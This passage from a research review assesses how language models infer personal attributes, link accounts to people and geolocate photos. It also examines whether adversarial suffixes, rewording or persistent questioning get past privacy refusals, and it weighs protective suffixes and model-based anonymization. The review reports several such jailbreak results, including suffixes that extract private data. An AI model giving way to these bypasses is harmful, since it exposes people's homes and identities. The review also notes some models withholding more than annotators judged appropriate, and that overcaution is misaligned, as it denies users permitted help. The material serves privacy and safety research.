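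The researchers then kept only the labels that matched the true attributes. This was a sensible way to clean the data, but it removed cases where the text had misled a careful reader. Such cases occur in real text. For example, someone who moved from Melbourne to Toronto may still complain about hook turns and so appear to live in Melbourne. Leaving out these cases makes SynthPAI easier than real text, although the lack of plain statements of fact makes it harder. These differences matter because so much research relies on SynthPAI. In September 2025, *Beyond PII* called it the only public data set for this purpose.

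Newer systems do better. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 86.7% on SynthPAI and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit users' posts. Its system identifies the posts behind each guess, but this doesn't make it more accurate, since strong methods that only read the text scored within two points of it on SynthPAI. With accuracy this high, some of the remaining errors may come from incorrect labels or from posts that don't contain the answer.

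### Linking an account to a person

Inferring someone's attributes is only a first step towards naming them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could identify the person behind an account.

The researchers began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked to their LinkedIn pages. After they removed names, links and other direct identifiers, a model with web search found the right person in 226 cases (67%). It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in most of the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

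In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its matches to be right. It found 45.1% of the people, against 0.1% for an older statistical method. At the same standard, it found only 2.8% of people across Reddit's film forums. It did better there when people had mentioned more of the same films in both places. With 90% of matches right, it found 3.1% of those who shared one film and 48.1% of those who shared ten or more.

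Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to find than people trying to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The system identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, and named the wrong person for 2 others. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so these numbers are uncertain.

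For the other 22 scientists, the system refused or gave no confident answer, and the researchers report only the combined total. This makes the result hard to use here, because a suffix might get the model past a refusal but can't supply evidence the model didn't find. Even if all 22 were refusals, scientists who were harder to identify might be overrepresented among them.

The main tests also assumed that everyone had a matching account to find. In reality, many people don't, and each of them is a chance for a false match. Let *π* be the share of people who have a match. Let *T* be the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, *M* the share whom it matches to the wrong account, and *F* the share of people without a match for whom it names someone anyway. The share of its matches that are right is

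*πT* / [*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*].

Suppose that *T* is 45% and that *M* and *F* are both 0.5%. If everyone has a match, 99% of the system's answers are right. If only one person in 100 has a match, that figure falls to 47%, even though *T*, *M* and *F* are unchanged.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a cautious system could find 9% of those people, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. I put much less weight on this estimate than on their other results, because it depends on the system having made no false matches among the 5,000 people without a match in the test, which is too few to establish such a low error rate. A single false match among them would have reduced the 90% to about 4%.

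Memorisation is harder to rule out than in the 2023 study, since the researchers suspect most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit. But they point out that the system did better when the models reasoned for longer, which memorisation alone wouldn't explain.

In a test that matched older and newer Reddit comments by the same people, Lermen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 Google model, summarise what the comments revealed about each of about 15,000 users. They dropped only 83 users, well under 1%, because the model refused over inappropriate content in the comments. The topic, and apparently not the profiling, caused the refusals, as with Google's models in 2023. The researchers doubt that providers can block account linking by refusal, since much of the work looks like ordinary summarising and searching.

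### Finding where a photo was taken

Photos are a better test in one respect, because the camera can record the true location and nobody has to guess it. In early 2025, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries (*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*). OpenAI's o1 named the right country 84.5% of the time but the right city only 14.2% of the time. Its median error was 183 km, compared with 3,737 km for eight volunteers with little or no practice. These models are now old, and an error of 183 km is too large to locate someone's home.

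*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models did very well at locating images like those on social media but struggled with less distinctive scenes.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested a situation closer to the one people worry about. They took 500 photos, including selfies and pictures of homes, in California with their own phones and asked 13 models for an address. A guess counted as precise if it was within 564 metres, the limit in California's privacy law. The table gives percentages for one guess per photo. The last column, which divides the third by the second, shows how often a model was precise when it answered.

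| Model | Photos answered | Precise, of all photos | Precise, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 19.7 | 23 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.8 | 14.7 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 17.4 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0 | 5.3 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.4 | 4.9 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 6.0 | 47 |
| People without expertise | 99.1 | 6.0 | 6 |

The best models found the right neighbourhood for about one photo in five, about three times as often as an untrained person. On average, the reasoning models made precise guesses 11 percentage points less often for photos of homes and their immediate surroundings, where privacy matters most, than for photos of a person in public.

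These are the first results here in which a suffix might have refusals to remove. The Claude models left about three quarters of the photos unanswered, and about 84% to 91% when they reasoned first. GPT-4o left 87% unanswered. These figures include more than refusals, because Luo and colleagues counted a photo as answered only if the model gave an address in the required format. A badly formatted reply or an honest "I can't tell" therefore counted the same as a refusal. The share answered also changed by up to 25 percentage points depending on whether they asked for one guess or three, which suggests that it reflected more than a fixed policy on privacy.

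GPT-4o precisely located 47% of the photos it answered. If it were as accurate on the rest, answering them all would add about 41 precise locations per 100 photos. But when the researchers used a different prompt in a further experiment, GPT-4o answered most of the photos it had previously left unanswered, and about 16% of those answers were precise. At that rate, the gain would be about 14 per 100. GPT-4o seems to have answered mainly when the location was easy, so at least some of its failures to answer may have been due to uncertainty.

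For GPT-5, which already answered most photos, the same calculation gives a gain of about 5 per 100. This assumes the unanswered photos were no harder than the others.

Human labels can also miss other attributes that are visible in photos, so a study that treats the labels as the truth can count correct answers as errors. In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models which of 67 private attributes were visible in 8,000 images that people had already labelled. The models often reported attributes that the labels left out. For each of five attributes, the researchers checked 50 of these disagreements in which all three models gave the same answer. For age group, the models were right in 64% of the cases, which means the labels had missed the attribute. For gender, they were right in only 18%,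 and they were often describing statues, drawings or dolls.

### Refusals by newer models

Providers have become stricter about requests to infer locations from photos. In October 2025, *Where on Earth?* (2025) still listed teaching models when to decline requests for a precise location as future research. By September 2026, major providers were using refusals as their first defence against such requests, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). Whether a model refused depended on how explicitly the request asked for a location. Hrynenko and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tömekçe and colleagues in which simple rewording got past the safeguards on inferring attributes from images.

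*Hiding in Plain Sight* also found that a model may work out a location in its reasoning and then refuse to give it. In such cases only the refusal keeps the user from getting the model's guess, so removing it would matter much more than it did for GPT-4 and the Reddit comments in 2023.

Providers' safety tests don't necessarily measure how often models refuse to infer private attributes. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), includes a category of tests called "personal-data", in which another model grades whether each reply is unsafe under OpenAI's policies. A reply can pass because the model refused, because it gave only general help, or because the policy allows the answer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how often the model refused. It is also unclear from the category's name whether the requests involved inference at all.

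With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. It had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse, but it trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could, an approach it calls safe completion. If a user asks where a photo of someone's house was taken, a model trained this way might name the state but leave out the street. Because that reply is a partial answer, a study of a suffix's effect would have to compare how precise the replies are with and without the suffix.

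## Experiments that remove refusals of requests about private information

No published study seems to have tested whether an adversarial suffix can get a model to infer personal attributes that it would otherwise refuse to infer. The closest work on text, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), uses an optimised suffix that people add to their own writing to make it harder for a model to profile them.

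Two kinds of experiment come close to testing whether adversarial suffixes remove refusals to infer personal attributes. Some researchers have removed these refusals with hand-written wording instead of a suffix. Others have used suffixes to obtain private strings, such as a bank account number, that the model only has to repeat.

### Personal attributes in ordinary photos

For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues collected photos that people had posted on Reddit, such as photos of their kitchens and bedrooms. Few showed any part of a person. The researchers labelled what they could infer about whoever posted each photo, then dropped any label that the person's last 100 comments contradicted. This left 554 labels in eight categories. In one example, a football team's logo on a dormitory wall suggests that the student comes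 from Wisconsin.

Researchers ended the refusals of GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, without searching for an adversarial suffix. When asked plainly, the model refused 54.5% of the requests on safety grounds and got 20.6% right. Rewording the requests by hand reduced refusals to 1.2% and raised accuracy to 76.0%. Further changes, meant to improve the model's reasoning, ended the refusals and raised accuracy to 77.6%, or about nine more correct labels.

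The drop in refusals cannot explain the whole rise from 20.6% to 76.0%. Refusals apparently counted as wrong answers, but even if GPT-4V had answered every refused request correctly, its score would have risen only to 75.1%. The rewording must also have led to correct answers to some requests that GPT-4V had previously answered incorrectly or without making a guess.

The rewording removed about 53 refusals per 100 requests, and GPT-4V was right about 77% of the time when it answered a reworded request. If the refused requests were no harder than the others, removing the refusals accounts for roughly 41 of the 55 extra correct answers per 100 requests. The other 14 or so came from better replies to requests that GPT-4V had not refused. A suffix that removed every refusal might add the 41 but would have no obvious way to add the 14, because it doesn't make the request clearer.

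### Where a photo was taken

*Hiding in Plain Sight* tested newer models that refuse more deliberately. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 29% of requests that explicitly asked for a photo's coordinates. The researchers then wrote three jailbreaks by hand, and the highest answer rates reached 100% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. However, these tests used the kind of request that the models already answered most often, so the jailbreaks alone did not raise the rate from 29% to 100%. In the paper's main experiments, the answer rate with a jailbreak was lower, reported as "over 70%" in one passage and above 80% in another.

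The jailbroken answers were off by about 20 km on average, which is often close enough to identify the right city but not someone's home. A few very bad guesses can raise an average a lot, so many answers may have been much closer. About 94% of the refusals still described the visual clues to the location in detail.

Whether a model should refuse depends on the photo. A tourist at a famous landmark probably doesn't mind if people know where the photo was taken, but someone at a political protest might. For *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had annotators decide whether a model should give the exact location of each of 1,200 photos, only the city or country, or nothing. They then asked the models in three ways: with one plain question, with a series of increasingly specific questions, and with an existing jailbreak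 that doesn't use an optimised suffix. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models gave a location when the annotators thought they should give nothing.

| Model | Plain question | Series of questions | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4 | 37.7 | 15.6 |
| o3 | 72.0 | 99.2 | 19.3 |
| o4-mini | 85.0 | 95.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.5 | 88.3 | 99.4 |
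| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 100 | 99.6 |

Most of these models usually disclosed the location without a jailbreak, so there were few refusals to remove. The jailbreak also made GPT-5 only slightly more precise, as the share of all 1,200 photos that it placed within 1 km of the correct location rose from 28.7% to 31.8%.

o3 disclosed far less in response to the jailbreak than to a plain question, and the share of photos it placed within 1 km fell from 25.0% to 8.9%. It may have detected the attack. But an ordinary series of questions, with nothing suspicious in them, got a location from o3 almost every time, so refusals that withstand a jailbreak can still fail when a user keeps asking.

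Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all three approaches best, but it was the least helpful. For 39% of all the photos, it answered the plain question with less detail than the annotators considered appropriate, compared with 7% for GPT-5.

### Personal data about a person in a photo

In *PII-VisBench*, Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open-weight vision-language models for personal data about the person in a photo. Some of the 200 faces belonged to celebrities, some belonged to people with little or no online presence, and 50 were computer-generated. For each face, the researchers asked for 20 kinds of data, from eye colour to passport number.

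Average refusal rates ranged from about 32% to 96% across models. They varied just as much with the kind of data requested, from 14% for the person's gender to 90% for a social security number. The models therefore refused most often when no photo could reveal the answer and least often when they could infer it.

The researchers also tried seven hand-written jailbreaks on four of the models. The averages here exclude two of the jailbreaks because the paper's text and table contradict each other about them. With the other five, the average refusal rate fell from about 71% to 48% on Qwen3 8B and from 96% to 84% on InternVL3 14B, barely changed on LLaVA 1.5 13B, and rose from 41% to 54% on Gemma 3 4B.

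The jailbreaks reduced refusals but didn't increase the share of answers that contained personal data. That share fell from 5.2% to about 2% on Qwen3 8B, and it fell or stayed about the same on the other three models. The jailbreaks seem to have turned many refusals into replies that didn't answer the question.

Even specific answers were usually wrong. For each group of faces, the researchers checked by hand the answers to 100 requests for names and dates of birth. The models were correct 7 times for the best-known people, twice for people with a moderate online presence, and never for people with hardly any. The last result is a little less informative because answers about obscure people often couldn't be checked against a public record. Still, nothing in the study suggests that a model can infer a stranger's date of birth from their face, with or without a jailbreak.

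### Suffixes used to obtain private strings

Suffixes appear in experiments on context leakage, where the private fact is already in the model's input. In *PIG*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) put invented personal data, such as addresses and bank account numbers, into the instructions that an application gives its model. They tried to extract the data with various jailbreaks, including suffixes found by the standard gradient-based search. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, whose weights they didn't have, they reused attacks that had worked on the open-weight models.

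The table shows success rates in per cent. In the last two columns, the model's instructions also told it to follow a privacy policy.

| Model | Direct request | Suffix | Direct request, policy added | Suffix, policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 40.7 | 100 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.8 | 100 | 4.3 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6 | 97.1 | 0.7 | 68.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4 | 31.4 | 0 | 8.6 |
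| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column shows high success rates for the first three models, but Llama 3 disclosed the data in response to 89.6% of direct requests, and the suffix added less than eight percentage points. The suffix had a much clearer effect once the privacy policy was in place. With the policy, direct requests to Llama 3 almost never succeeded, and the suffix brought the success rate back up to 68.6%. A suffix can clearly overcome an open-weight model's refusal to disclose private data, but it adds little when the model already complies with direct requests.

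On the two closed models, the suffixes did no better than asking directly. The published percentages are consistent with 35 tests per model. If so, GPT-4o complied twice with a suffix and three times without one, a difference too small to be meaningful. Claude's zero still leaves room for a low success rate, since a suffix that works 8% of the time would fail all 35 tests in about one experiment in 20. But the results do rule out success rates close to those on Vicuna, and they fit the generally poor transfer of suffixes to newer closed models.

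In this benchmark, the same test can count as both a refusal and a successful attack. Llama 2 refused in 91.4% of the tests with a suffix, yet the attack succeeded in 31.4%, so at least 22.8% of the tests counted as both. A model can evidently open with a refusal and then give the data anyway.

*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. The team, which included Zou and Kolter from the original 2023 suffix search, wrote 500 scenarios in which a model holds a confidential fact and a password, and may reveal the fact only to a user who gives the password. A program checked each reply for the exact strings. The researchers searched for suffixes on Llama 3 8B and reused them on the other models. They also tried one fixed, hand-written jailbreak.

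The first three columns of the table show the percentage of times the model correctly withheld both the fact and the password from a user without the password. The last two show the percentage of times it correctly revealed the fact to a user who had the password.

| Model | Withheld, no attack | Withheld, suffix | Withheld, hand-written jailbreak | Revealed, no attack | Revealed, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
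| Llama 3 8B | 99.4 | 84.8 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.4 | 46.6 | 22.4 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.4 | 92.2 | 15.0 | 92.6 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 99.8 | 40.4 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83.4 | 65.4 |
| o3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.2 | 64.4 |

The suffixes removed some refusals on the model used to find them and very few on most others. The hand-written jailbreak removed far more on every open-weight model and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it required no search.

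With the suffixes added, GPT-4o and o3 leaked nothing and became much more likely to refuse users who had given the right password. o3 reacted similarly to the jailbreak in the photo study. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse any request that looks like a known type of jailbreak. If so, adding a gibberish suffix to a question about someone's home city might make such a model less willing to guess.

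Llama 3 8B did much worse against suffixes in Wang and colleagues' benchmark than in Sam and colleagues' benchmark. The two teams used different scenarios and instructions, and they may also have marked replies differently. Sam and colleagues required the exact string, while Wang and colleagues may have accepted any reply that contained a plausible one.

### Asking for memorised email addresses

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked four open-weight models for the email addresses of employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed. These emails were probably in the models' training data. With a suffix, Llama 3 never refused, and 95% of its replies passed a loose test for an approximate match, but none of the four models produced a correct address.

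Accuracy improved when the prompt included some example answers. Depending on the model, between 10% and 55% of addresses were then correct with a suffix and between 9.5% and 47% without one, and two of the four models did slightly better without it. The examples evidently helped far more than the suffix did. The improvement may not reflect memorisation, because company addresses tend to follow a pattern, and a model that has seen the pattern can construct an address it never memorised.

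### Repeating a string and making an inference

When a model's input contains a bank account number, a refusal may be the only thing that keeps the model from revealing it. If an adversarial suffix removes the refusal, the model usually outputs the correct number.

When a model has to infer a person's home city, an adversarial suffix doesn't help it find clues or interpret them. The model can comply with the request and still name the wrong city, and the user may have no way to tell.

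The high success rates on Vicuna and Mistral are good evidence that suffixes can overcome refusals about private data. But the number of correct inferences that would follow is hard to estimate from these rates, because it also depends on whether the jailbreak makes the model less accurate.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. If a model's normal accuracy is *a* and its accuracy when jailbroken is *a*ⱼ, the tax is

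*t* = (*a* − *a*ⱼ) / *a*.

The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when it is jailbroken, so a fall from 80% to 76% is a tax of 5%. Some jailbreaks had almost no tax, while others, which rewrote much of the request, had a tax of up to 92% in mathematics. A suffix leaves the request unchanged, so its tax should be low. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that several Claude models lost almost none of their accuracy on multiple-choice science questions when suffixes were used.

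Nobody has measured the tax for attribute inference. If it is low there too, what matters most is how many refusals a suffix removes. Suppose someone uses a suffix only on the requests that a model refuses, and it removes a share *s* of those refusals. Out of *N* requests, the extra correct answers number

*N* × *r* × *s* × *a* × (1 − *t*),

where *r* is the refusal rate. Take GPT-4V's refusal rate of 54.5% and accuracy of about 77%, and assume no tax. If a transferred suffix removed 6% of the refusals, close to its success rate on GPT-4o in the context-leakage test, it would add two or three correct answers per 100 requests. The rewording by Tömekçe and colleagues added about 41 by removing nearly all the refusals. The 6% comes from another model and another task, so this is only an illustration, but a suffix would have to transfer far better than that to compete.

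### Whether easier methods make suffixes irrelevant

Adversarial suffixes may not matter much for attribute inference, because users have easier ways to get an answer. They can reword the request, as in the GPT-4V experiment, or give the photo to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. For text, they may not need a workaround, since GPT-4 never refused in the Reddit study.

The case is especially strong for anyone who searches for suffixes. The standard search requires the weights of an open-weight model, and someone who has those weights can ask that model directly. A suffix is useful to this person only if it transfers to a closed model that refuses the request but would answer it better than the open model.

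Tömekçe and colleagues conclude that stricter safeguards on closed models would still leave people able to infer personal attributes with open-weight ones. The best open-weight model they tested, CogAgent-VQA, was right 66.4% of the time, against 77.6% for GPT-4V. They also found that models' ability to infer attributes closely tracked their general ability, as Staab and colleagues had found for text. Open-weight models should therefore get better at inferring attributes as they improve generally, and a developer can't easily hold back this one skill.

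The obvious reply is that 66.4% isn't 77.6%. For a person's place of residence, the gap was wider, at 70.1% against 87.0%. It is possible to work out what this advantage is worth. Someone who has both models can use the closed one when it answers and the open one when it refuses. If their accuracies are *a*꜀ and *a*ₒ, a perfect bypass of the closed model's refusals adds

*N* × *r* × (*a*꜀ − *a*ₒ)

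correct answers. With the 2024 figures, that is 100 × 0.545 × 0.112, or about six per 100 requests. Without the open model, the same bypass would add about 42. The substitute removes most of the value of the bypass but not all of it. (This again assumes that the refused requests are of average difficulty.)

Closed models have had a larger advantage in locating photos precisely. *Hiding in Plain Sight* left open-weight models out of its tests on the grounds that they can't yet locate ordinary photos precisely. That seems too strong, because when Yang and colleagues asked models a series of questions, Llama 4 Maverick placed 22.4% of photos within 1 km, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5. But on Luo and colleagues' photos from California, the best closed model found the right neighbourhood more than twice as often as Llama 4 Maverick, which would matter to someone trying to find a particular house.

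Better refusals would also make a bypass more useful. If GPT-4V had refused every request, a perfect bypass would have added about 11 correct answers per 100 instead of six. Rewording might also stop working, which would make any attack that still worked more useful. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted a jailbreak that worked on most of its rivals, and researchers are trying to make refusals more discriminating. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (October 2026) uses Yang and colleagues' photos to test ways of getting four open-weight models to adjust how much they disclose according to context. If such work succeeds on closed models, users will have fewer easy ways around a refusal.

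This is a good argument for taking bypasses seriously, but a weaker one for focusing on suffixes. Suffixes would become important if a closed model resisted rewording and follow-up questions but complied when given a transferred suffix. No model in these experiments did so. GPT-4o and o3 withheld every confidential fact when a suffix was added to the prompt. o3 also resisted the jailbreak in the photo study, but it told almost everyone where a picture was taken if they kept asking.

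## Trials of protections people can apply to their own text and photos

Because users can often get around a provider's refusals, some researchers have tried to protect posts and photos before anyone gives them to a model. People who post a comment can't choose which model a stranger will use or how the stranger will word the request, but they can add a suffix that makes models refuse or rewrite the comment so that it reveals less.

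### A suffix that causes refusals

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues used an adversarial suffix to encourage refusals rather than prevent them. The suffix goes at the end of a person's own post. If someone later pastes the post into a model and asks for the author's age or city, the model is more likely to refuse.

*Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) tested a simpler form of the idea, in which people's own profiles contained instructions to the model. These instructions hid email addresses from language models better than the other countermeasures in the study. The technique is a form of prompt injection, used here to protect the profile owner's information.

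The search for a protective suffix exploits how predictable refusals are. In the first stage, the program makes random changes to the suffix and keeps those that make "I" a more probable first word of the reply. But "I" could also begin "I think the author lives in Melbourne", so in the second stage the program looks for changes that also make the next word a refusal word, such as "cannot". The rest of the refusal usually follows, as it did when Qi and colleagues wrote refusal openings into models' replies.

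The table shows how often four open-weight models inferred the right attribute from a set of invented comments, in per cent.

| Model | No suffix | Suffix | Suffix, attacker guesses after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2 | 4.4 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 49.7 | 6.5 | 17.6 |

The last column is a stricter measure. It assumes that an attacker who gets a refusal picks an answer at random. If the model answers *C* of *N* questions correctly, and each question *i* that it refuses has *k*ᵢ possible answers, the attacker's success rate is

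(*C* + Σ 1/*k*ᵢ) / *N*,

with the sum taken over the refused questions. Suppose a model refuses 100 questions, half about sex, with two options, and half about income, with five. Guessing gets 25 of the first half and 10 of the second half right on average.

About 12 of the 14 points for Llama 2 7B come from such guesses. An attacker could make them without reading the post, so they don't show that the post revealed anything. The measure is less strict than it looks in another respect, because it treats one refusal as the end of the attack, when a real attacker could reword the request or try a different model.

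Qwen2.5 7B follows instructions so readily that it may begin with a refusal and then guess anyway, so the researchers instead searched for a suffix that makes a particular wrong answer likely, such as "male" when the author is a woman. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%, and to about 5% when they also rewrote the comments.

Wrong answers are a risky form of protection when there are only two options. An attacker who notices the suffix and knows that it usually reverses the answer can take "male" to mean "female". This matters less for a home city, where ruling out one wrong answer leaves thousands of possibilities. An attacker who doesn't notice the suffix will believe something false about the author, which could also cause trouble.

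### Removing the suffix

Yan and colleagues tested two ways of deleting the suffix. In one, they removed up to 64 characters from the end of the post. In the other, they had GPT-4o find and remove strange text before the model made its inference.

| Model | No suffix | Suffix | End of post cut off | Cleaned by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7 | 1.7 | 27.4 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 33.9 |

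The researchers take these results as a sign of robustness, since accuracy usually stayed near or below half its original level. That seems generous, because neither attack was very sophisticated, and in three of the four cases it restored more than 40% of the original accuracy. Someone who reads the post can see where the gibberish starts and delete all of it, leaving the original comment, including the hook turn. The suffix also worked at the beginning or in the middle of a post, where a program that only trims the end would miss it, but a person could still delete it.

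They did not test paraphrasing. It would probably defeat a protective suffix, because the suffix depends on its exact tokens, while a paraphrase tends to keep the facts that give the author away. Defences against adversarial suffixes, such as windowed perplexity filters and random changes to characters, could also defeat protective ones. The person posting, like a provider, has to commit to a defence before attackers choose their method.

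The search needs the model's probabilities for each possible next word. It doesn't need gradients, so it requires less access than the standard suffix search, but the researchers still couldn't run it on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested only their rewriting method on these closed models. The main result, a drop from about 50% to below 5%, therefore applies to open-weight models, and the suffix protects the person posting only if the stranger uses one that responds to it.

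There is some evidence that a suffix can transfer to other models. One found using three Llama models together also worked on two Llama 3.2 models that were not part of the search, lowering accuracy from 33.1% to 6.9% on one and from 54.1% to zero on the other. But all of these models are from one family. The suffix might affect closed models for a different reason, since GPT-4o and o3 refused more often in the password test when the prompt contained a gibberish suffix. It is not known whether they would also refuse more often if the gibberish were inside a stranger's comment.

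It is also unclear how much the search contributes, because it starts from a fragment that the researchers wrote by hand, and they don't report how well this fragment works alone. If most of the protection comes from a plain instruction to refuse, people could use one without any search, and attackers could find it just as easily.

A program that compares meanings rated the text with and without the suffix about 98% similar, which is unsurprising because the original words are all still there. The study didn't test what readers think of a comment that ends in junk, or whether the suffix also interferes with harmless uses, such as translating the post.

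### Rewriting text with a model's help

Rewriting removes the clues, so it doesn't depend on getting a model to refuse. In the hook-turn comment, replacing "hook turn" with "turn" would remove the main reason to think of Melbourne.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used two models to anonymize text. The first infers details about the author and gives its reasoning. The second rewrites the parts that supported those inferences, and the first is then run on the new version. The process can stop when the first model no longer infers anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

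The researchers tried this on 426 of the shorter profiles from their earlier Reddit study. GPT-4 could infer 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after masking with Microsoft's commercial tool from that study, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting with GPT-4. Five rounds of rewriting without the feedback worked less well than two rounds with it.

Much of what GPT-4 could still infer after three rounds was fairly coarse. It could work out the country for 46.1% of the labels that gave only a country, but the city for only 1.3% of those that gave a city. Microsoft's tool left 24.6% of the cities open to inference. Hiding the city matters much more than hiding the country to someone worried about a stalker.

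Some correct inferences can survive rewriting because they rest on stereotypes. Staab and colleagues mention a comment about shades of lipstick. The rewriting had removed every direct sign that the commenter was a woman, but GPT-4 still guessed that she was. The only way to prevent this is to change the subject, which removes most of the comment's content.

Fifty people rated the rewritten texts, which were based on invented comments to avoid exposing anyone. The table gives the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

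| Text | Readable | Meaning kept | Acceptable as a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked by Microsoft's tool | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Rewritten, one round | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten, two rounds | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Rewritten, three rounds | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Each round made the text a little less faithful to the original without making it harder to read. Because the rewrite still reads smoothly, users could fail to notice that it has dropped something they wanted to say.

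GPT-4 supplied the feedback and ran the final test, so the rewrites may have been better at hiding clues from GPT-4 than from other models. Yan and colleagues tested the same method with different models, which is a useful check. They also added two kinds of guidance for the rewriting model: a list of the words that a Llama model gave most attention to, and a step-by-step account of how an attacker would reach the answer. These are GPT-4o's percentage accuracy figures on the invented comments.

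| Method | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 39.0 | 25.7 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 28.4 | 26.7 |

The extra guidance helped the weaker rewriting model considerably. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the older, simpler method did slightly better on this test, but the newer one did better on SynthPAI and on a small set of real Reddit comments. The additional privacy came with somewhat lower text quality. A language model that scored the texts for meaning, readability and invented details gave the newer method 87 and 81 out of 100 in two comparisons, against 88 and 92 for the older method.

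Yan and colleagues argue that rewriting can't fully prevent inferences about attributes with few possible values. On Llama 2 13B, rewriting reduced accuracy on location from 73.6% to 6.9%, but on gender only from 79.2% to 52.8%, whereas the suffix reduced accuracy on gender to zero. The gender comparison is misleading because 52.8% is hardly better than guessing between two options, and an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess. Income supports their argument better, since accuracy after rewriting was still 41.2%, about twice what guessing among five bands would achieve.

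Staab and colleagues put the cost of rewriting a comment with GPT-4 at up to 3.5 cents per round. In their earlier study, GPT-4 profiled a person from all of their comments for about four cents, so protecting a long posting history costs far more than profiling the person who wrote it. Rewriting also doesn't protect old comments that strangers have already copied.

People who use a commercial model for this also have to send it the text they are worried about. Running a model locally avoids that, and Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B came close to GPT-4, but few people own a computer that can run a model that large. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the feedback method can badly damage a text's usefulness when smaller local models do the rewriting. *GRASP* (2026) tries to solve this by training one small model to rewrite the text, attack it, and judge whether the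 result is still worth posting.

### Whether people can protect their text themselves

People would need less help protecting their writing if they could tell what a model will infer from it. *Beyond PII*, by Wang, Feamster and colleagues, tested this ability in 240 US adults in June and July 2025. Each participant read four short SynthPAI comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes. Participants didn't know that only one attribute could be inferred from each comment.

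Participants rated the inferable attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. The researchers compare this with 40% for random answers, because two of the five ratings counted as correct. This baseline is rather low, since someone who skipped the middle rating and tossed a coin between "likely" and "unlikely" would get 50%. On a second measure that also gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes, participants averaged 0.58. The coin-tosser would again get 0.50, so people seem only slightly able to foresee inferences.

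Location was the easiest attribute to foresee, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%. People who used chatbots more often did no better.

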